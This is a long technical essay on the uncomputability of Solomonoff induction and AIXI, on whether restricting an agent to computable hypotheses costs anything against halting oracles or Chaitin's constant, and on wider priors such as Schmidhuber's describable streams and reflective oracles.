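No method can compute M. If one could, Putnam's construction would produce a computable stream, and M would assign its first n digits a probability of at most 0.6^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. But some program prints that stream, and the coin tosses produce this program with a fixed positive probability, so M must give the first n digits at least that probability, however large n is.

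### How uncomputable are Solomonoff induction and AIXI?

The predictions are harder to compute than the prior. A prediction is one probability divided by another, and as the estimates of both rise, their ratio may go up or down. A program's estimates can converge to the right prediction, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. The predictions are therefore limit-computable, or Δ2 in the arithmetical hierarchy.

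Sterkenburg proves that a program cannot even approximate the predictions from below. Suppose it could. We would write 1s until the program confirmed that the predicted probability of another 1 was above one half, then write a 0, and repeat. Each wait would end, because the record so far followed by 1s forever is computable, so the predictor would learn it. The whole stream would be computable too, yet the predictor would give a 1 a probability above one half each time a 0 came.

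*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places several versions of the Solomonoff prior in the hierarchy. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) does the same for AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI weighs possible environments the way the Solomonoff prior weighs streams, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The AIXI results in the table are for an agent with an unlimited lifetime.

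| What one wants to compute | Level |
|---|---|
| The Solomonoff prior's probability for a record | Σ1, but not computable |
| Its prediction for the next digit | Δ2, but not computable |
| The prior without programs that fall silent | Π2, but not Δ2 |
| Predictions from that prior | Δ3, but not Δ2 |
| AIXI's actions, as Hutter first defined them | At most Δ4, but not Δ2 |
| AIXI's actions, with a revised definition of value | At most Δ3 |
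| Nearly optimal actions, with the revised definition | Δ2, but not computable |

A program with a halting oracle can compute any quantity at level Δ3 in the limit. The lower bounds in the rows on silent programs and AIXI hold for particular choices of the universal machine.

The third row is relevant to whether an agent should sort its hypotheses. To remove the programs that eventually stop printing, the agent must know which programs print forever, and that is as hard as deciding totality. If the agent excludes every program that might stop, no program can approximate the resulting prior, even in the limit. Keeping the doubtful programs makes the prior easier to approximate.

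AIXI has two further difficulties. First, two actions may have exactly the same expected reward, and approximation can never confirm that they are equal. An agent can avoid this problem by accepting any action within some small margin of the best. Even an agent that already knew its computable environment would need such a margin to be sure of choosing an action in finite time. Second, Hutter's original definition assumes that the observations never stop. Leike and Hutter avoid this assumption by calculating the value of each step from the value of the next.

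With both changes, an agent can approximate nearly optimal behaviour in the limit. Leike and Hutter consider this the minimum a theoretical ideal must offer to guide practical research.

### Could an AI understand the theory behind it?

Demski argued in *Why Turing Machines Aren't the Most General Type of Model* that an AI limited to computable models could not understand its own design, because the theory behind that design is uncomputable, although a human could understand the general principle.

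Running Solomonoff induction is a different ability from stating it or proving things about it. No program or human can run it exactly, but a program can store and print the definition of M(x), which takes one sentence. Programs can also prove things about the theory. The proof that M is uncomputable is a finite argument about programs, and a proof assistant could check it. If understanding a theory means being able to state it and work out its consequences, an AI needs no uncomputable abilities to understand Solomonoff induction.

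Demski's conclusion is more plausible if understanding requires a hypothesis that could account for the agent's observations. Suppose a box reported, for every possible record in turn, whether M's probability that a 1 comes next is above one half. No program could generate these reports, because such a program would let us carry out Putnam's construction against M. A Solomonoff predictor therefore has no deterministic program for this box among its hypotheses, so it cannot fully represent another exact Solomonoff predictor.

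However, Levin's class does contain M. The agent could easily simulate a world whose data followed M's probabilities by feeding coin tosses to the universal machine. But it cannot simulate someone calculating M's predictions. Any AI that people built on the theory would only approximate it, as Demski acknowledges. Such an AI would be a program, so computable hypotheses could describe it and others like it.

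Demski's remedy was to let an AI use any model that it can express in formal logic, as he thought physicists and mathematicians already do. He anticipated the objection from Gödel's theorem that no formal system fully comprehends itself, and replied that the same seems to be true of humans. The remedy addresses a real gap. A Solomonoff predictor gives probabilities to digits, and may predict that mathematicians will print a certain theorem, but it has no separate degree of belief that the theorem is true. That is a reason to add beliefs about statements, which does not require adding uncomputable worlds. (Reflective oracles, a later proposal, instead allow agents to model others of their own kind.)

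### Can an ideal that no program reaches still guide one?

Solomonoff called his uncomputable method a "gold standard" for induction, which real methods could approximate. Neth argues that this defence conflicts with the reply to another objection, that the prior depends on the choice of machine. After ten 0s, for example, a prior based on one machine may favour another 0, while a prior based on a stranger machine favours a 1. Defenders reply that the choice matters less and less as data accumulate, because any two Solomonoff priors assign probability one to their agreeing in the limit. But this is true of the uncomputable priors, and their computable approximations may never agree.

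The reason is that, by Putnam's construction, every computable prior that assigns probabilities without losses gives some computable stream a probability of zero, and different priors may exclude different streams. Suppose one prior gives a positive probability to the stream of 0s, and another treats every digit as a coin toss. As the 0s accumulate, the probability that they will continue forever approaches one under the first prior but stays at zero under the second, so the same evidence increases their disagreement.

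One could reply that the uncomputable prior gives the agent's real beliefs, and that the approximations are only tools for calculating them. Neth doubts that a physical agent could adopt such a prior, since it seems that an agent can represent and act on only a computable one. Allowing more computing time as data come in does not help. Sterkenburg notes that if a program decides when to stop calculating, the result is a computable predictor, which Putnam's construction defeats. If no program can make that decision, the ideal is unattainable.

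Everyone can secure agreement by giving positive weight to the same limited class of measures. Neth objects that this makes substantive assumptions about the world, which the Solomonoff prior was meant to avoid. That is true, but the assumptions could be mild. If the class contained every measure that a primitive recursive program can calculate, it would exclude only hypotheses that take an extremely long time to compute.

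Sterkenburg raises a more damaging objection to the idea of a gold standard. For any computable method, however bad, we can choose a universal machine and a time limit that make the method an approximation to some Solomonoff prior, so the advice to approximate the ideal rules out no computable method. A researcher also needs to know which approximations work well on limited data, and universal convergence does not establish that. Sterkenburg recommends examining the assumptions built into each learning method and asking what data they suit.

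One can still defend Bayesian reasoning more modestly, as a norm for agents with limited powers. Such an agent can choose a computable prior, update it consistently, and accept that the prior reflects assumptions that may be wrong. Neth notes that his dilemma creates no new problem for subjective Bayesians, who never expected a universal prior.

Such an agent also has strong guarantees if its hypothesis class contains the truth. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) measures the error of a prediction by the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when the predicted and true probabilities agree and at most 2. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 1 in 2^20, a predictor that averages over its hypotheses has an expected total error of less than 14, however long it runs. The corresponding bound for a predictor that always follows its most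 probable hypothesis is about 22 million, although its actual error is often much smaller.

Belot shows that a computable Bayesian can become confident of the right predictions on every stream in a collection only if a total predictor could learn them all, which means that a program can list streams that include the whole collection. If the agent only has to give the right digit a higher probability than the wrong one, it can match any computable predictor, including a partial one. Belot's construction starts with a probability of one half and moves it slightly up or down when the predictor answers. The longer the predictor takes, the smaller the change. A program can therefore calculate the probability to any accuracy without knowing whether the predictor will ever answer.

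A Bayesian agent of this kind can copy Podnieks's predictor, and so predict every computable stream with an error rate that falls to zero. This is consistent with Putnam's argument because the agent's probabilities stay so close to one half that its log-loss is nearly as high as if it always assigned one half. To make a prediction, the agent must determine whether its probability is above or below one half, which it can never do if the predictor it copies never produces an output.

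Belot proves that if a computable prior gives probability one to the computable streams, then on at least one self-describing stream it never reaches a point after which it always favours the right digit. A computable prior that succeeds on every self-describing stream must therefore give some probability to the uncomputable streams, even if the agent knows that its data are computable. It is an open question whether the same trade-off arises for predictors whose error rate only has to fall to zero. Giving probability to uncomputable streams does not require an uncomputable hypothesis, because the hypothesis of a fair coin is computable and already does so.

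## Does an agent lose anything by ruling out an uncomputable world?

An agent that gives credence only to computable hypotheses seems bound to go wrong in an uncomputable world. Dai made this case with a story in 2005. Aliens tell us that some physical laws are uncomputable and that they can make halting oracles, black boxes that answer one question an hour. They give us a free sample and offer to sell more, but nobody may open the boxes. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. But an AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Its prior covers only computable worlds, so it gives halting oracles a probability of zero and attributes the sample's success to chance.

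Dai concluded that this kind of prior fails to capture what we mean by induction, since enough evidence would convince people that the box works. A more powerful prior has a similar problem. If the AI's hypotheses were programs that could consult a halting oracle, the AI would still give zero probability to a box that answers halting questions about those programs.

No test could fully establish the aliens' claim. But the AI rules it out before any testing, and we can ask what that costs.

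### How well the AI would predict the box

The AI's prior does give the endless stream of correct answers a probability of zero. It does not follow that the AI must treat each correct answer as luck. Suppose we ask the box about the first million programs, listed in order of length. A program can reproduce all the correct answers if it stores a single number c, which is how many of the million programs halt:

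1. Run all million programs in parallel.
2. Wait until c of them have halted.
3. Answer "halts" for those c programs and "never halts" for the rest.

The number c takes about 20 binary digits. If the instructions take another 100, the Solomonoff prior gives the whole record a probability of at least 1 in 2^120, so the AI's total log-loss is at most 120 bits. The AI loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct answer a probability of one half or less, so this happens at most 120 times in a million. Bārzdiņš published the trick in 1968.

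So the AI would come to expect correct answers from the box, but it would never accept that they will continue forever. Each time the list doubles in length, c needs about one more binary digit, and the AI loses about one more bit. On average, it behaves as if there were an even chance of at least one surprise before the list next doubles. A predictor whose hypotheses included halting oracles, and which had one to consult, would lose only a fixed number of bits, all at the start. After a trillion answers, which would take more than 100 million years at one an hour, the AI would be about 40 bits worse off, plus the length of the instructions.

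The AI would do much worse if the box printed the digits of Chaitin's constant, Ω. Ω is the probability that a program halts if we choose its binary digits by tossing a coin, on a machine whose programs mark their own end. With the first 20 binary digits of Ω, we can solve the halting problem for every program of up to 20 digits. We run all programs in parallel and add 2^−length for each one that halts, until the total reaches the number given by the 20 digits. Any program of up to 20 digits that is still running will never halt, because halting would push the total above Ω.

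Ω encodes the answers to the halting problem with so little redundancy that no program much shorter than n bits can print its first n binary digits. The AI would lose about one bit on every digit, while a predictor with a halting oracle would lose almost nothing. An agent restricted to computable hypotheses can therefore fall behind an uncomputable rival without limit. But people who believed the aliens could not predict the digits either, unless they had a halting oracle.

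### Hypotheses as methods

Yudkowsky replied along these lines in the 2009 thread that Dai started. On his view, Solomonoff's mixture is meant to do as well as any computable probability distribution that someone could put over the universe, which doesn't require assuming that the universe itself is computable. If people who believe in the box make their forecasts by a computable method, some program in the mixture follows that method, so in this account the programs represent ways of reasoning rather than worlds.

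Sterkenburg draws the same distinction. A predictor is universally reliable if it converges to the right predictions in every computable world, and universally optimal if it does about as well as every computable method in any world, computable or not. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knew, nature was not bound by the computability restrictions that apply to statisticians. Sterkenburg compares optimality with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach conceded that nobody can show that induction will work, but hoped to show that it works if any method does.

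The theorem behind Yudkowsky's reply has a short proof. Let μ1, μ2, ... be predictors with positive weights w1, w2, ..., and let the mixture give each record x the probability

ξ(x) = w1 μ1(x) + w2 μ2(x) + ...

1. No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wi μi(x) for every i. In other words, the mixture dominates each predictor, because its probability for every record is at least a fixed positive fraction of the predictor's.
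2. The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its digits, each given the digits before it. A predictor's total log-loss is therefore −log₂ of the probability it gave to the whole record.
3. Taking logarithms in step 1, the mixture's log-loss is at most that of μi plus log₂(1/wi).

A predictor with a 100-bit description has a weight of about 2^−100, so the mixture loses at most about 100 bits more than that predictor in total, however long the record. If a weather forecaster loses 600,000 bits over a million days, the mixture loses at most about 600,100. This bound holds whether the record was produced by a program, a halting oracle or an adversary. The convergence theorems for Bayesian agents, by contrast, require the true hypothesis to be in the agent's hypothesis class.

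*Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, a post on the forum LessWrong, confirms Yudkowsky's claim but calls the proof tricky. Since Solomonoff's programs print definite digits and the rivals give probabilities, we can connect them with a short program that turns any forecaster into a source of digits. It reads coin tosses as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, prints 1 if that number is below the forecaster's probability of a 1 and 0 otherwise, and repeats this for each new digit. If the forecaster gives a 1 a probability of 70 per cent, the program prints 1 with that probability. These extra instructions are why the claim says "about" 100 bits, and their length depends on the universal machine but not on the data.

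Whether 100 bits is a small loss depends on the stakes. Another post, *does solomonoff always win*, describes a game in which each player starts with a fixed sum, bets some of it at even odds on each digit, and can never go into debt. If players divide their money between 0 and 1 according to their probabilities, each bit of log-loss halves their final wealth. A rival with 100 bits less log-loss therefore ends up 2^100 (about 10^30) times richer. The mixture never falls further behind than that, but someone who trusted the aliens from the start could win a great deal before the mixture's predictions caught up.

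### Using an oracle without a hypothesis about oracles

The mixture can exploit a halting oracle even though the box is not one under any of its hypotheses. Suppose the record contains each answer from the box, followed by the mathematicians' later verdict on the same program, and the two always agree. A short program can predict each verdict by copying the box's earlier answer, and treat the box's answers as coin tosses. By dominance, the mixture's total log-loss is at most slightly higher than this short program's.

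Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, study records in which every second digit repeats the one before it and the other digits can be anything, even uncomputable. They remark that any child would learn the pattern, so a good predictor should too. They prove that Solomonoff's predictor learns it on every such record if it is normalised, meaning that its probabilities for 0 and 1 are rescaled to add up to one. The normalised predictor also learns any other pattern for which a total program can output, at each point, either the next digit or a signal that it makes no prediction.

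The unnormalised version can fail to learn even simple copying. This doesn't contradict dominance, because the bound applies only to the total over all digits. The predictor can keep losing on the copied digits if it keeps gaining as much on the others.

A second theorem in the same paper covers a box that prints Ω. Suppose the record alternates between digits of Ω and correct verdicts on whether particular programs halt. A program can predict the verdicts by reading the digits so far and running the parallel procedure described above. If the digits were wrong, it might run forever waiting for a total that is never reached, so it is only a partial program. Lattimore and colleagues show that the theorem still holds as long as the program always produces an output on the actual record. The normalised predictor will therefore come to give the correct verdicts a probability close to 1, using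 only programs. They suspect that the result fails if a program runs forever whenever it has no prediction to make.

Learning such a pattern may take a very long time. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, compare it with learning a record that is computable throughout. If such a record has a 100-bit description, the probabilities the predictor gives to wrong digits add up to at most about 69, plus a constant. For a pattern inside an arbitrary record, they bound the sum of the squares of these probabilities, and the bound grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. They obtain a much better, polynomial bound for rules that classify each input as 0 or 1 and that a program can apply within a fixed computable time limit.

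A real box might be right only 99 per cent of the time. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether their theorem extends to patterns that hold with some probability. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves that it does for a variant of the predictor that uses a reflective oracle, but the question remains open for the ordinary predictor.

A commenter on *does solomonoff always win* thought that people could easily beat the mixture by asking a halting oracle for the digits of Ω. They could if they kept the oracle's replies to themselves, but only because they would have data that the mixture lacks. If the replies went into the shared record before the digits had to be predicted, the mixture could copy them too. Dai had considered a related case, in which a person augments himself with uncomputable physics and so acquires an uncomputable prior. He suggested that a Bayesian agent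 might do the same by building an external device, since the agent and the device together would form an extended agent with such a prior.

### A sequence built to defeat the predictor

Dai accepted that a computable person who came to believe in uncomputable physics would gain no obvious advantage from it. But he offered several counterexamples to the claim that the mixture keeps up with every computable rival. In one, a being with more computing power than any program uses Putnam's construction against the Solomonoff predictor, always writing the opposite of its guess. A program that always guesses 0 does better, because it is right whenever the predictor guesses 1. This happens infinitely often, since a predictor that kept guessing 0 would receive only 1s and eventually switch.

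*does solomonoff always win* turns this into a game in which each guess wins or loses a dollar. After n rounds the predictor is n dollars in debt. The balances of "always guess 0" and "always guess 1" add up to zero, so at least one of these strategies is not in debt.

The Solomonoff predictor does almost as well as anyone could when measured by log-loss. A rival that gives every digit a probability of one half loses exactly one bit per digit. If this rival has a weight of 2^−10, the Solomonoff predictor can lose at most 10 bits more in total, however long the sequence. Whenever it gives the actual digit a probability of 40 per cent or less, it loses at least 0.32 bits more than the rival, and it never recovers this loss because it never gives the actual digit more than one half. It can therefore give the actual digit such a low probability at most 31 times. Its probabilities approach one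 half, as Yudkowsky had expected, but a game that counts errors penalises a wrong prediction made with 50.0001 per cent probability as heavily as one made with complete certainty.

Yudkowsky also thought such cases were exceptional, because they require an adversary more intelligent than the predictor. The post replies that calling them rare requires a prior over all sequences, including uncomputable ones, and nobody has a satisfactory one. Dai argues from Berry's paradox that nobody could. Several commenters gave a better answer by pointing out that the same trick works against any deterministic rule for guessing, so the example gives no reason to replace the Solomonoff predictor with another such rule.

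It does give a reason to guess at random. Suppose the player picks a computable strategy at random each round, giving a strategy less weight after each mistake, and the adversary cannot foresee the choice. If the digits are coin tosses, either "always guess 0" or "always guess 1" will typically be ahead of the player's expected score by an amount that grows like the square root of the number of rounds. One commenter's claim that the player's expected score would stay within a constant of the best computable strategy's is therefore too strong.

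However, the standard result in learning theory is nearly as good. Against a rival with a 100-bit description, a suitable choice of weights keeps the expected number of extra mistakes below about 5,900 in a million rounds, and the share of rounds with extra mistakes falls towards zero as the game gets longer. The Solomonoff predictor does badly in Dai's example because the adversary knows its guess in advance.

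### Betting on busy beaver numbers

Dai's next example has no adversary. The record consists of BB(1) 1s and a 0, then BB(2) 1s and a 0, then BB(4) 1s and a 0, and so on, doubling the number of states each time. In each round the player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 1 always pays 2^−100. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the next digit is 0, and nothing otherwise. The player should therefore bet on 0 only if its probability is above 2^−100.

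Dai argues that after the first few rounds a person should always bet on 1, because the 0s are so far apart that betting on 0 until one appears would lose far more than the eventual win returns. The Solomonoff predictor instead bets on 0 at points that are simple to describe. After a run of L 1s, for example, it assigns a probability above 2^−100 to the next run ending at 2L, or at 3L² + 4, and it loses all these bets. It also fails to predict the 0 that eventually comes, because no short program can calculate the next busy beaver number from the earlier ones.

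The theorem about selected digits, which Lattimore and colleagues published two years later, answers part of this argument for the normalised predictor. A total program can predict that no run will end at twice the length of the previous one, and on this record it is always right. The predictor's probability for that stopping point therefore tends to zero, and it eventually stops betting on it. This could take 2^100 runs, but the wasted bets would add up to only 1 by then. The same applies to 3L² + 4 and to any other stopping point that a total program can calculate from the previous runs. However, the theorem deals with one such rule at a time. At every stage there may be faster-growing rules whose stopping points the predictor still gives too much probability, so the theorem does not show that the wasted bets ever stop.

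Dai foresaw the objection that these bets become too rare to matter. He suggested a slower-growing sequence, in which the length of each run is the smallest number that takes more than 100 binary digits to describe, given the earlier lengths. No run is then longer than about 2^101, and the wasted bets are a substantial share of the total. But the sequence is again adversarial, because each 0 comes at the first place that is too complicated for the predictor to expect it.

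The game still shows that a low log-loss does not guarantee good decisions. After the first few rounds, a predictor that always gives 0 a probability just below 2^−100 makes the right bet every time. But it incurs a small log-loss on every 1, and the runs are so long that its total log-loss is vastly higher than the Solomonoff predictor's. The payoffs depend only on whether a probability is above or below a threshold, which log-loss does not measure.

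### Probabilities that nobody can calculate

Dai also imagined someone who believes the next digit will be 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and can place a bet that pays BB(101) if it is. Nobody can work out either number in practice, but BB(101) is larger than BB(100), so the bet pays more than 1 on average. Dai saw no reason to disallow such beliefs, and thought the Solomonoff prior was no longer the best if one allowed them.

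But 1/BB(100) is a single number, so some program calculates it, such as one that runs the right 100-state machine and counts its steps. The machine's rules take fewer than 2,000 bits, so this belief is already in the mixture. The belief's weight there is tiny compared with what a person might give it, because the person can write "1/BB(100)" without knowing which machine it is. For 1/BB(2^100), the program would be so long that the dominance bound would be useless in practice.

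An infinite series of such beliefs can fall outside the mixture. Suppose someone forecasts each day that the probability of a 1 is "the nth digit of Ω", and the data are the digits of Ω. A judge with a halting oracle would give these forecasts a perfect score, but a judge who needs actual numbers could not score them yet, because the forecaster has not supplied any. A commenter on *does solomonoff always win* pointed out that if both sides may use such notation, we can form a mixture of all the consistent predictors it can express. The proof of dominance applies to this mixture too.

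Dai's example still shows that the person can choose the better bet without calculating what either is worth, by proving that one is worth more than the other. This requires reasoning about mathematical statements.

### A sheet of digits

In a variant of Dai's story, the aliens sell a sheet of paper with what they claim are the first thousand digits of Ω. Mathematicians quickly verify the first few digits and, over several generations, a few more. One might object that people become more confident with each verified digit, while the Solomonoff predictor will always give the next digit a 50 per cent chance of being correct, because the digits of Ω look random to every program.

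Predicting the digits on the sheet is different from predicting the verified digits that come later. The predictor does give each digit a probability of about one half as it first reads the sheet. But the sheet is then part of the record, and the verified digits repeat it. A program that copies the sheet is very simple. Suppose it is 30 bits longer than a program that treats the verified digits as coin tosses. Each match doubles the odds in favour of copying, so the two programs are equally probable after 30 matches, and after 40 the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of copying.

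But the mathematicians may never reach 40 matches. To work out n digits of Ω, they must determine which programs of up to n digits halt, and any sound set of axioms that a program can list is enough to prove only finitely many digits. After just 10 matches, the odds in this example are still about a million to one against copying. A person who initially gave the aliens a one per cent chance of being honest would by then think the sheet about 10 times more likely to be genuine than not.

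The disagreement comes from how much each side trusted the sheet at the start and has little to do with allowing for uncomputable worlds. People have seen many documents that turned out to be accurate, and a predictor with the same experience would need fewer extra digits to describe copying.

### Which agents the guarantee covers

The mixture that does as well as every computable method is not computable. Sterkenburg argues that this undermines the claim of optimality, because if the possible methods are the computable ones, the mixture is not a possible method. Allowing methods that a program can approximate in the limit does not help, because Putnam's argument applies again with a halting oracle, and again at every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy. In the 2009 thread, Demski raised a related worry that other uncomputable distributions dominate the Solomonoff prior, so it is not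 the only one that does as well as every computable rival.

But the proof of dominance works for any list of predictors. A program can list the forecasters whose probabilities are primitive recursive, and a mixture of these is computable. The mixture loses at most log₂(1/w) bits to a forecaster of weight w, even if the data come from a genuine halting oracle. An AI that someone could build can therefore have the same kind of guarantee against a more limited set of forecasters. It would predict the box's answers less well than the ideal AI, because it could not use the program that waits for c others to halt, which may take far too long. It could still learn that the mathematicians' verdicts agree with the box's answers.

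Another objection is to the premise in Yudkowsky's reply that human reasoning is computable. Much of the evidence for this premise is that brains obey physical laws, and that the laws we know are computable. If the aliens in Dai's story are right about physics, that evidence is much weaker. Anyone who defends the premise by appealing to computable physics is therefore assuming that the aliens are wrong.

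The Church–Turing thesis offers some independent support, because it does not depend on the laws of physics. But it covers only methods with explicit rules, not intuition. If someone's brain contained an uncomputable process, their forecasts might beat the mixture's by an unlimited amount. The mixture could limit this gap only if the person announced each forecast in advance, so that it could learn to copy their forecasts.

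The theorem also concerns agents that only make predictions. A comment on *does solomonoff always win* gives a game in which the player chooses 1 or −1 in the first round, the universe then also chooses 1 or −1, and the player receives the product of the two numbers in every later round. A player who makes an unlucky first choice loses every later round, whatever it learns. Similarly, an AI that never asks the box a question learns nothing from it. But the same problem arises in computable worlds, so ruling out uncomputable ones does not cause it.

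### Facts that nobody will observe

In a later post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai asks whether an AI that approximates Solomonoff induction might do as well as any other agent we could build, even without what we would consider correct beliefs. If the AI cares only about what it will observe, the dominance theorem makes this plausible for prediction, but Dai's betting games show that it is less certain for decisions. If the AI cares about other things, accurate predictions may not be enough.

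An agent might care whether a box that answers halting questions is right about every program. An agent restricted to computable worlds is certain that it is not. This certainty cannot affect any bet that pays out on a fixed date, because such a bet depends on finitely many answers, and some computable hypothesis agrees with a true oracle on all of them. The certainty would matter if the agent wanted a perfect halting oracle to exist for its own sake, because it would then pay nothing for the box, however many tests the box had passed.

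In a less exotic case, we can launch one of two sealed greenhouses into space, and no signal from either will ever reach us. Each contains a computer running a different program, and the heating fails if the program halts. According to the box, which has passed thousands of tests, the first program will halt and the second never will. Anyone who cares about the plants has a good reason to launch the second greenhouse. An agent that only predicts its own observations has no such reason, because it will observe the same thing afterwards whichever one it launches.

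Adding uncomputable worlds to the agent's hypotheses would not solve this problem, because a computable hypothesis can already describe both greenhouses. To use the box's answer as evidence about whether a program halts, the agent needs degrees of belief about mathematical statements, which a Solomonoff predictor lacks.

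## What else could an agent reason with besides computable hypotheses?

The most direct response to Dai's story about the aliens is to give the agent more hypotheses, including that of a perfect halting oracle. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out a way to do this in 2000, five years before Dai told the story.

### Programs that may correct their output

The programs behind the Solomonoff prior never change a digit once they have written it. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber also considers programs that can revise earlier digits. He calls a stream describable if some program prints it and revises each digit only finitely many times.

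The answers to the halting problem form a describable stream. A program can write a 0 for every item on a list of programs and inputs, run them all in parallel, and change a 0 to a 1 when the matching run halts. Each digit changes at most once and is eventually right, but nobody watching the output can tell whether a 0 is final. Schmidhuber imagines a universe that uses these digits wherever its physics seems to call for random ones. A short program describes this universe's whole history, but no program could print that history without corrections.

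With a halting oracle, a program can print any describable stream without corrections. It runs the correcting program and queries the oracle after each step to check whether the first digit will ever change again. Once the answer is no, it prints the digit and moves on to the next. Conversely, a program without an oracle can imitate one that has it, provided it can correct its output. It answers "never halts" to every query while running the programs in question, and whenever one of them halts, it goes back to that query and redoes the work from there.

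To turn such programs into a prior, we can feed coin tosses to a universal machine, as Solomonoff did. The result depends on what the machine may do:

| Machine that reads the coin tosses | Is a perfect halting oracle among the hypotheses? | Can a program approximate the prior in the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Never corrects its output (the Solomonoff prior) | No | Yes, from below |
| May correct its output only upwards | Yes | Yes |
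| May correct its output freely | Yes | No |
| Never corrects its output, but consults a halting oracle | Yes | No |

"Upwards" means that corrections may only increase the output, read as a binary fraction. Changing a 0 to a 1 is allowed, so such a machine can print the halting answers. It can also print Ω, the halting probability, because a program can approach Ω from below. If the program for the halting answers has 200 digits, this prior gives every correct record from the aliens' box a probability of at least 1 in 2^200. An agent that used it would lose at most 200 bits on the box, however many questions people asked, while the AI in Dai's story loses about one more bit each time the list of questions doubles.

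A program can approximate this agent's predictions in the limit, which is also the best any program can do for Solomonoff's. The agent therefore answers Dai's original complaint without being harder to approximate. However, the improvement applies only to the ideal agent. An agent that has to predict by a deadline uses a computable method, whichever prior it is trying to approximate, and by the dominance theorem the Solomonoff prior loses at most a fixed number of bits to any such method.

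No program can approximate the last two priors in the table, even in the limit. If one could, we could use a halting oracle to carry out Putnam's construction against that prior and produce a describable stream that it fails to learn. This would be a contradiction, because both priors give every describable stream a positive probability. A machine that may correct its output freely can also flip a digit back and forth forever, and Schmidhuber adapts Turing's proof to show that no program can tell, even in the limit, which programs eventually settle.

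Demski suggested in the 2009 thread with Dai that one could still partially approximate such a prior by using a theorem prover to find descriptions that provably settle. He wondered whether this would differ significantly from approximating the Solomonoff prior. A few days later he concluded that no prior that computers can approximate strictly dominates Solomonoff's. That is true of approximation from below, but the prior in the second row is a counterexample for approximation in the limit.

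Schmidhuber himself suspected that the most plausible prior instead favours worlds that are quick to compute. His "speed prior" gives everything that takes longer than t steps to compute a total probability of about 1/t.

### Why there is no widest class

In 2007, Demski proposed allowing any model that formal logic can express, which goes further than any of these machines. A natural way to turn this proposal into a prior is to give each object some probability for every definition of it, and less for longer definitions. A commenter on Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asked what such a prior would do with the definition "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". (The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, which the standard axioms neither prove nor disprove.) The reply was that the probability goes to whichever number is correct,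 even if nobody can find out which.

So a prior over definable things requires a definition of truth. Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define its own truths, and the same holds for any sufficiently strong language. Dai concluded that if aliens claimed to have a device that correctly labels every statement of the language as true or false, the prior would give their claim a probability of zero. The device only has to judge statements of the original language. This answers one commenter's objection that the device is impossible because we could ask it whether it will answer "no" to this very question, since that question belongs to a richer language. For arithmetic, the labels would form a stream like the one in Kelly and Schulte's theorem, and a program can test such a stream if it includes some extra information.

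Moving to the richer language does not end the problem. Dai argues this from Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest whole number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words", a phrase that has fewer than twenty words and seems to define that number. Dai took an arbitrary prior P and considered the first object to which P gives a probability below 1/(3↑↑↑3), where 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. This description of the object is short, so a prior that favours simple things should give the object a much higher probability, but P does not.

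Demski asked whether this relies on the assumption that only the length of a description matters. Dai replied with a version that uses only dominance. With smaller numbers than his, it runs as follows:

1. Let P be any definable prior over finite objects, such as whole numbers.
2. For each n, let x(n) be the first object to which P gives a probability below 1/4^n. There must be one, because infinitely many objects share a total probability of at most 1.
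3. Define a new prior P′ that gives each object half of its probability under P, and adds an extra 1/2^(n+1) to x(n) for each n.
4. P′ gives x(n) more than 2^(n−1) times the probability that P does. This factor grows without limit, so P does not dominate P′.

P′ dominates P, since it gives every object at least half the probability that P does. We can define P′ in any language that can refer to P, so P′ is at most one level higher in Tarski's hierarchy, where each language can define truth for the one below. Applying the same steps to P′ gives another prior that P′ fails to dominate, and so on indefinitely.

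The new prior P′ may be in the same computability class as P. If P is computable, a slight variant of P′ is computable too. Marcus Hutter proved the corresponding result for priors that a program can approximate in the limit, and Schmidhuber includes it in his paper. The Solomonoff prior dominates everything in its own class only because approximating a probability from below can never establish that it is small. No program can therefore verify that it has found x(n), so P′ falls outside the class.

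In the 2008 blog post *Godel incompleteness is not a sufficient measure of completeness*, Demski imagined climbing this ladder with computers that run for larger and larger infinite times. He thought a computer allowed any infinity it needed might compute every well-defined value, though he admitted he did not know. Dai's argument makes it doubtful that such a computer could provide a universal prior. A definite prior has to stop at some level, and P′ is then a well-defined prior that it does not dominate. Demski accepted in 2009 that a prior meant to cover every well-defined prior would not itself be well defined.

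This weakens the original case for admitting uncomputable worlds, which was that an agent with only computable hypotheses is certain that something conceivable is false. The same is true of an agent with any other definable class of hypotheses. Someone who wants to include halting oracles but nothing beyond them needs a further reason, such as evidence about which devices physics might permit.

It is also unclear whether P's low probability for x(n) is a mistake. Dai replied in the comments that we cannot rule out uncomputable physics that would let someone find x(n) and show it to us. If P is the Solomonoff prior, the physics would have to be uncomputable, because a program that found x(n) would be a short description of it, and the prior would then give x(n) a much higher probability than 1/4^n once n was large.

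### Agents that can model each other

A Solomonoff predictor cannot fully represent another exact Solomonoff predictor, and predictors that use the wider priors cannot fully represent others of their own kind. This matters most when agents have to predict each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the problem with Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ.

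Suppose both players are deterministic programs and each predicts the other perfectly. If the first is going to choose heads, the second chooses tails, but then the first would have chosen tails too. If each player tries to predict the other by running its program, neither ever finishes. Giving the players a halting oracle does not help, because it only answers questions about programs that have no oracle.

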